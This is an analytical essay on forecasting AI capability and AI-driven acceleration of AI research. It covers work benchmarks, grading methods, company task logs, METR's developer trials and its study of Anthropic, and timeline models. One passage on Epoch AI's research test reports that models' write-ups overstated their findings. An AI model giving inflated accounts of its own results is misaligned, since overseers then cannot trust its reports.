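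The kind of work probably explains more. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Many RLI projects require the agent to operate a 3D or video program by looking at the screen, and METR found far shorter time horizons for that kind of computer use than for software tasks. AI may therefore improve quickly on the RLI if it gets better at using a computer. GPT-6 Astra came out after the July results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for its predecessor, and took about half as long per task.

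AI's performance also depends on how much context it is given. A GDPval request includes everything needed to answer it, in up to 38 attached files, and AI does worse when Patwardhan and colleagues leave some of that out. Epoch AI's tasks require the model to find the background for itself, as an employee would. Apart from limits such as having no body, the main obstacles that stop today's chatbots from saving workers more time are private data and companies' own software, according to Wan and colleagues. Better writing or reasoning won't give a model access to either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third test, and concluded that even high scores on them would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

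A model's score can range from near zero to well over half depending on how success is defined. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks. The top model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A grader who gives partial credit would score the stronger models much higher, but the difference would matter much less to a client who needs a correct report.

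Published scores on the same test can differ widely. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported in July 2026 that agents had completed 26.2% of the assignments on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. In September OpenAI published a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Models had improved in the meantime, but most of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because OpenAI's table gives even the older Fable 5 a score of 48.7%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's later figures for the same test are partial-credit scores.

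The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its pass rate for older models matched the human average of about 3%, then tested it on two newer models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI grading is therefore reasonable for EconEvals, which compares models with each other, but a bad way to settle a forecast that AI will complete a certain share of tasks. The error also grew with newer models, so a forecast graded this way might appear to come true early.

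Human graders apply different standards. A worker who asks whether an answer is good enough to use will pass work that loses to an expert's version in a direct comparison. An employer like Epoch AI, whose reputation depends on its charts and articles, may reject work that another company would accept. Its test is therefore a good guide to when Epoch AI will hand its own tasks to AI, but a weaker guide to when other employers will.

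Different tests rank different models first. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch AI's tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra led by 5.5 points, though Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also rank GPT-6.2 Astra first. They think GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks aren't worth the price of a frontier model. Their test, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields like chip design and finance, where they expect frontier models to matter most. That is a sensible choice for comparing these models, but a high score on GDPx would be weak evidence about white-collar work as a whole.

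This makes some forecasts hard to score, including Suleyman's forecast that AI will reach human-level performance on most professional tasks. If a 70.9% win rate on GDPval counts as human-level, GPT-5.2 had reached it two months before he spoke. But on the RLI, Fable 5 was still far below human level in July.

### One job, six pieces of work

One of the RLI's projects shows how an AI could win most comparisons and still fail to deliver. A client supplies a scanned floor plan, site photographs and some measurements, and wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The images are supposed to come from a 3D model of the room.

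Suppose this amounts to six pieces of work: the floor plan, two furniture layouts, the 3D model and two images. GDPval-style graders compare each piece with the architect's version, without seeing the other five, and the AI wins every comparison except the 3D model, for a win rate of 83%. But if the 3D model has a wall in the wrong place, the client can't use it to plan the building work, and the attractive images show a bathroom that doesn't fit the room.

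GPT-5.5 did something similar on the real project. Its image of the bathroom looked good but came from an image generator, and its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader who saw only the image might well have preferred it. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to catch the problem.

Even if no piece depended on another, an AI with a 70.9% chance of matching the architect on each piece would match the architect on all six only 13% of the time. But a client will often accept something slightly worse than the architect's best. If half of the pieces that fell short were still acceptable, the AI would deliver a usable set 39% of the time. Its chances would improve further if it noticed and fixed its own mistakes, which was the purpose of the critic agent in the July tests. The architect could also rebuild the 3D model, redo the images and keep the rest of the AI's work. The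 AI's attempt would still count as a failure on the RLI, even if it had saved the architect a day's work.

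## Evidence from AI used in everyday work

The Remote Labor Index can't measure how much time the architect saved, because nobody in the test goes on to use the AI's work. Employees do use it in a workplace, and their companies can keep work logs, which record what employees asked for and how it turned out. The logs cover work that somebody needed done, often with vague instructions, private files and half-finished code. But researchers can't tell from a log what the same employees would have achieved without AI. To measure that, they run controlled trials in which people may use AI for some tasks but not for others.

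### OpenAI's logs

OpenAI published the most detailed figures of this kind in September 2026 and updated its method for a second release in November. The figures cover tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents. These "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The records cover most of their use of agents. An AI classifier estimated the task lengths and verdicts. For its September chart, OpenAI left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

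For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as OpenAI reported in November. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varies even more with the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
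| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. For broader groups of tasks between August and October, TechRadar gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain part of the pattern, if checking a training run is usually a shorter job than writing serving code.

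Some evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier supports the 72% figure for technical questions. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead.

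These rates apply only to the work that researchers hand over, so an agent that completes 46% of the three-hour tasks it receives is some way from doing 46% of the research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote between January and August. OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all of them, according to Infobae. Those in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said the same of GPT-6 Astra, but described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

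The mix of tasks has also changed. In January, researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they used them more for everything, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. That shift could raise the average success rate even if the models didn't improve. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the total, overall success rises from 30% to 47%.

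But researchers have also begun to delegate higher-level work, which should lower the success rate. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the gain comes from these changes in what researchers delegate. The company could find out by giving the October models the requests from March.

### Google's figures

Google DeepMind released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, its main model of September 2026, but the chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says humans remain involved in the parts that AI is taking over.

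AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, but only 11.9% of code changes in September went through with very little human involvement. The first figure supports a forecast that AI would write most of the code, but the second, which is still low, is more relevant to a forecast that AI would do software engineers' tasks from end to end.

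### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam says he thinks the logs from Google and OpenAI discredit the best-known forecasts. He starts with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

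Naam then compares these lengths with the 80% horizons converted from ECI scores. Those horizons are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, AI would by now be completing tasks several months long, a length Naam puts at more than 100 times too high.

Such a gap would not matter for long if real-world performance were improving as fast as benchmark performance. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. The most important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If that continues, the projected dates will be too early by a margin that grows each month.

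### How much of the gap is real

The companies and METR probably measure task length differently. Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to the work, and in their small comparison such contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a time estimated for one of them would be much shorter than a newcomer's time on the same task. Naam acknowledges that this could account for a difference of up to tenfold but argues that the 33-fold gap is far larger. Dividing 33 by METR's range of five to 18 leaves a gap of between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold.

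An AI's estimates of task length may also be wrong. Epoch AI notes that in METR's checks they were consistently within a factor of two to three of human estimates. But METR's AI had full transcripts of the agents' work, while Epoch AI used only the code changes and some data about them. Epoch AI cautions that METR's result doesn't carry over to its own study, and it may not carry over to OpenAI's classifier either. If the classifier rated every task at a third of its true length, OpenAI's 16 minutes would be 48 and the gap would shrink to a factor of 11. An equal error in the other direction would widen it to about 100.

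Choosing the 80% level makes the gap look larger than it does at 50%. OpenAI's headline rates are enough for a rough comparison using METR's logistic curve. Treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
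| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50%, METR's 27 hours for the best public models is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The contractors' lack of context could explain the entire difference, since 12 is well within METR's range of five to 18. At 80%, METR's horizon would be about 5.4 hours if the usual ratio between the two levels held, which is 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Lack of context might explain nearly all of that too, but only if its true effect is at the top of METR's range. The logs therefore match METR's results fairly well on what agents can sometimes do, and less well on what they do reliably.

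Ordinary office problems could cause some of the unreliability. Lee points out that in real workplaces it isn't always clear what needs doing, and the goal may change along the way. A researcher may type one line and expect to explain the rest later, or ask for a file that the agent has no permission to open. Such a request can fail however long the job would take. If 10% of OpenAI's requests were impossible for reasons like these, the 50% horizon on the remaining requests would be 3.0 hours instead of 2.2, and the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16.

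Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and gives a hint that the problem is real. The curve through OpenAI's headline rates reaches 80% at 16 minutes without any adjustment, whereas Naam had to adjust the figure upwards to get to 16. So agents seem to fail at short tasks more often than their record on long ones would suggest, as one would expect if some failures had nothing to do with length.

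Horizons of a few minutes also need care because Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between two and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. Both of Naam's figures are in that range. If the same were true of the companies' tasks, a small rise in success could move the 80% horizon from nine minutes to 30, and most of the difference between Google and OpenAI would mean very little. However, a job that takes an insider 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors an hour and a half or more, which is outside that range. Nguyen and Fithian's finding and the contractors' lack of context can each be used to shrink Naam's gap, but applying both in full would count some of the same minutes twice.

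The relevant success rate depends on what happens to the failures. A researcher who gives an agent a 2.8-hour task with a 46% chance of success saves 78 minutes on average, before the time spent checking. Delegating is clearly worthwhile if checking takes 15 minutes, but the researcher would do better to work alone if mistakes are so well hidden that finding them takes 90 minutes. So agents can be very useful at the 50% level to someone who can check their work quickly. A forecast that AI will replace that person should be judged at the 80% level at least, and Marcus would ask for 95% or 99%. Naam chose the right level for judging claims about replacement.

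### Whether the gap is growing

OpenAI's headline rates support Naam's claim that the gap is widening, but much more strongly at 80% than at 50%. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that implies a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as METR's. At that rate, time horizons would have grown 3.8-fold over the seven months from March to October. In the table, they grew 2.6-fold at 50% and 1.3-fold at 80%.

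The 80% row is fragile because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under eight months instead of 19. OpenAI's charts cover several task lengths, so Naam's own estimate should be steadier than this one. But Naam's comparison covers only the four months from June, which is a short time to establish a trend.

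In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four hours. The horizon at the March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, and this result doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. That is hard to call slow progress, unless most of the gain came from researchers handing over easier kinds of work.

Forecasters can most safely use the logs as a second starting point. From 2.2 hours in October, the 50% horizon needs about 6.2 doublings to reach a work month of 167 hours. It would get there around May 2029 if it doubles every five months, or around September 2028 at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. On METR's own tasks, the horizon would reach the same threshold in September 2027, so a forecast of month-long projects should state whether the month is an experienced employee's or a newcomer's.

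The essayist Richard Hanania prefers market indicators to the views of people in the industry. A critic responded that METR's horizons, the ECI and the machine-learning test RE-Bench all show exponential growth, and that this points to very short timelines. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart as a sign that such graphs can mislead. This is a fair reply to someone who reads a benchmark horizon as a description of office work, but a weaker reply to the claim of exponential growth, since OpenAI's success rate on three-hour tasks also doubled in seven months.

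METR published its harder tests on the same day as Naam's post, so they are not a reply to it. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it. METR has long said that its times describe a new hire or freelancer, which addresses much of the complaint about the size of the gap. It doesn't address the complaint about growth, because a fixed ratio between newcomers' and insiders' times would lower the whole trend line without making it less steep.

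### Trials with software developers

Logs have no comparison group, and METR tried to supply one in its trials with software developers. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* reports that developers lost time steering the AI, waiting for it, and finding and fixing its errors.

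The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are several generations newer. But the misjudgement is a reason to be cautious about surveys, because people who enjoyed using a tool were wrong about whether it had made them faster.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable. METR (2026) attributed this mainly to significantly more developers refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR was also paying less than before, which may have changed who signed up.

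Refusals like these can hide a large benefit. Imagine ten developers, five of whom work twice as fast with AI and five of whom gain nothing. On average, AI cuts their time by 25%. If the five who benefit won't give up AI even for a few tasks, the trial includes only the other five and finds no effect. Some developers who did take part held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, which can also make the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

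Agents have also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. A developer might run four agents at the same time, each taking two hours on a job that would take one hour by hand. Each task then takes twice as long with AI, but the developer finishes all four in two hours instead of four. At OpenAI, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

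In its February update, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with*. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that METR did not conclude that productivity had risen by 18%, though some readers took the update as proof that it had. The refusals suggest that developers value AI highly, but they can't show how much faster it makes them, since the developers in the first trial also thought, mistakenly, that they were working faster.

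This is a problem for forecasts of an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project now bases mainly on uplift, the speed-up that such trials are supposed to measure. As AI improves, fewer good developers will agree to work without it. METR published a survey in May instead, and has looked at using AI to analyse transcripts of agents' work. A survey is open to the misjudgement that METR itself documented. Transcripts avoid that problem, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

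A trial could instead let everyone use AI but give half of them last year's model. Fewer developers would refuse to take part, and the result would show how much more work people finish with a year of AI progress, though not how much faster they are than without AI.

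## What could speed progress up or slow it down

Every date projected so far assumes a pace of progress, usually one close to the recent pace. AI could change that pace by helping the developers who build it work faster.

When models write the code for experiments, researchers can test more ideas. A few of those ideas make training more efficient, so the next model is better and takes on more of the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If each round of improvement helps more than the last, progress keeps accelerating. But the gains can also shrink, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, and an experiment that takes ten minutes to write may still need a lot of chips for a week.

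### Faster researchers and faster progress

Speeding up researchers is different from speeding up progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a researcher speed-up of four as the point at which Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or giving up AI and having technical staff who each did four hours of work in an hour, including meetings and thinking. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 had averaged four, but Redwood Research thought a true speed-up that large was very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate from the same spring of about 1.6 for research engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

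Even a true speed-up of four would not make models improve four times as fast. Some progress comes from using more chips, which faster researchers don't supply. The rest comes from better methods, and finding those takes experiments as well as people. A simple formula shows the effect:

$$A = (1-s) + s\,m^{a}$$

Here *A* is the pace of progress compared with the pace without AI's help, *m* is the researchers' speed-up, and *s* is the share of past progress that came from better methods. The exponent *a* is 1 if doubling researchers' speed doubles their rate of discovery, and lower if they spend time waiting for experiments. The table uses 0.5 for both *s* and *a*, a round number chosen for illustration, not an estimate.

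| Researchers' speed-up | Pace of finding better methods | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, AI has to make researchers nearly six times as fast before overall progress runs at 1.7 times its old pace.

Nobody knows the value of *m* at any company. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People probably use AI for some jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that code is as good as the old code and no wordier, then under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. That assumption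 about the code is very uncertain, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

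The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access.

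METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Based partly on evidence other than the index, most of the team settled on "around twice", but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

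The 1.9 figure covers only Anthropic's models, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Either way, a forecast about frontier AI in general should probably use a figure lower than 1.9, unless it depends only on the leading company and that company is Anthropic.

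METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which removes the most obvious rival explanation. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model raised their productivity. The average answer in October was about 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In the illustrative formula, a speed-up of 12 would roughly double overall progress, but a more pessimistic exponent of 0.3 would multiply it by only 1.6.

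METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR also thinks that Anthropic's progress before then may have been unusually slow, which would make any later increase look larger. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, so the 80% is an informed guess.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed key estimates of algorithmic progress, as well as details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, from the roughly 100 pages METR had submitted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. In a post reproduced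 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

That is a reasonable defence. METR was well placed to judge, and it wrote the estimate and controlled the conclusions itself, rather than Anthropic, but it did not control what the public could see. The redacted material may support the estimate better than the published index does, but a forecaster who can't see that material shouldn't assume that 1.9 is as precise as the printed interval implies.

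### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of speed-up, which can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the baseline pace. The baseline reflects both the pace Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had observed without that help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

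Anthropic's position changed quickly. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of less than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

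On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to its stock-market filing, it declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

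The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" a doubling. Counting expectations makes sense because the research behind a faster pace is already finished by the time the pace shows up in benchmark scores, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But counting them also makes the declaration a forecast by Anthropic, not a second measurement that confirms METR's. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

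The share sale may also have influenced the statement, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks early. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the same filing presents AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so investors could read the statement as good news.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project's model simulates the feedback. It centers on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently AI software uses it. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding and at research taste. Both speed up the search for better software, which raises effective compute again. In August 2026 the project began to simulate the training of the leading AI model, because a better method has no effect until somebody trains a model with it. This change made very sudden takeoffs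 less likely in the simulation.

The model can't calculate by itself how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs, so the forecasters have to supply an anchor, a quantity they can measure now and extrapolate to the level that corresponds to AC. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have combined three anchors (time horizon, coding uplift and revenue), which each author weights differently.

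A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

$$\text{months to AC} = D \times \log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift ($u_{\text{now}}$) of 2, a doubling time (*D*) of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC ($u_{\text{AC}}$). Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

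The doubling-time estimate starts from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to five months because colleagues thought growth was slower. Estimates of the current uplift ranged from an average of 4 in Anthropic's survey down to 1.04–1.2 in METR's trial with developers, which METR considered too low.

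| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's trial range) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's trial range) | 5 months | About May 2030 |

Much of the disagreement about when AC will arrive is therefore about the present. Someone who believes Anthropic's staff gets a date three years earlier than someone who takes the bottom of METR's trial range at face value. The full forecasts in August each spanned more than three years. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Eli Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

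METR's study then changed the whole group's views. Lifland and colleagues combined the doubled pace with the 80% guess to estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. One way to get this figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. Anthropic also published a figure of 1.7, but it measured total acceleration, so the match is a coincidence. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

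In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues said a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was likely in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They supported these forecasts with several simple extrapolations and a version of the full model filtered to keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

| Method | What it extends | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered full model | Simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
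| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing benefit from each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI assists with or leads | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Feedback through software alone | During 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

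The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback and because, in its median case, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The dates are later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The research-taste method leaves out further acceleration, so it would normally be conservative, but it starts from a recent pace that METR calls very uncertain. Davidson's model applies only if better software can keep accelerating progress without extra chips, which is the main point in dispute. The labour-uplift date is the latest even though it relies on self-reports, which may be too optimistic.

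Five of these dates fall in the same year, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Much of that evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic and from Anthropic's staff surveys and chart of automated tasks. If the company's acceleration turns out to be a factor of 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, AI would account for a factor of about 1.2, and most of the reason for the November revision would disappear.

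Filtering for simulations that match what seems to have happened assumes that the model was right and an unlikely outcome occurred. The model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance, so it may instead be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and could not reach strong conclusions. Their revision is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but there is little basis for preferring February 2027 to the end of that year.

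### Tests of AI doing AI research

SAR would need AI to come up with research ideas and judge them, not just implement them quickly. Two tests from 2026 suggest this is still hard.

In October Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results give little evidence about whether models can invent such methods.

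In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had answered the questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's report that AI sped up progress at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. In OpenAI's task logs, people also did most of the planning. An agent that does a week of engineering in a day can greatly speed up a laboratory even if its own ideas are poor, as long as someone else has good ones.

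The tests are weak evidence against a doubled pace and stronger evidence against SAR in early 2027. But they cover only one training method and two research questions, and Epoch AI's uncontaminated results come from models that are no longer the best. METR also heard of "signs of life" suggesting that important autonomous contributions could come soon. Repeating Epoch AI's test with a method discovered after the newest models finished training would show whether the 15% figure is rising quickly.

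### Chips and money

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to spending and other inputs, which matter for explaining past progress as well as predicting future progress. If a company hires more researchers, buys more data and runs more experiments while it adopts AI tools, its models may improve faster for reasons unrelated to the tools. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in all of these other inputs.

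An earlier acceleration had a separate cause of this kind. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, argues that this source of speed will run out. When reinforcement learning used little of a company's computing power, the company could expand it very quickly by taking chips from other uses. Going from 1% of the computing budget to 50% is a fiftyfold increase, but after that the share can at most double. The article predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth in time horizons would slow from about tenfold a year. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is still equal to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hasn't shown up yet.

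Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That slowdown came before the acceleration at Anthropic, so the recent trend lines already include it. Projections from those lines would put the thresholds too early only if growth slowed further. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in chips, data or methods over the next 12 months, which is half the forecast period, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

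AI companies don't yet earn enough to pay for their chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing listed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's share offer valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion, about half the figure the press had reported before the company began presenting the offer to investors.

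Anthropic still looks able to afford the next year. Of the $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading, and expected another $84.6 billion from the offer and a private sale of shares. Together, these would be about three times the amount due, before counting any revenue.

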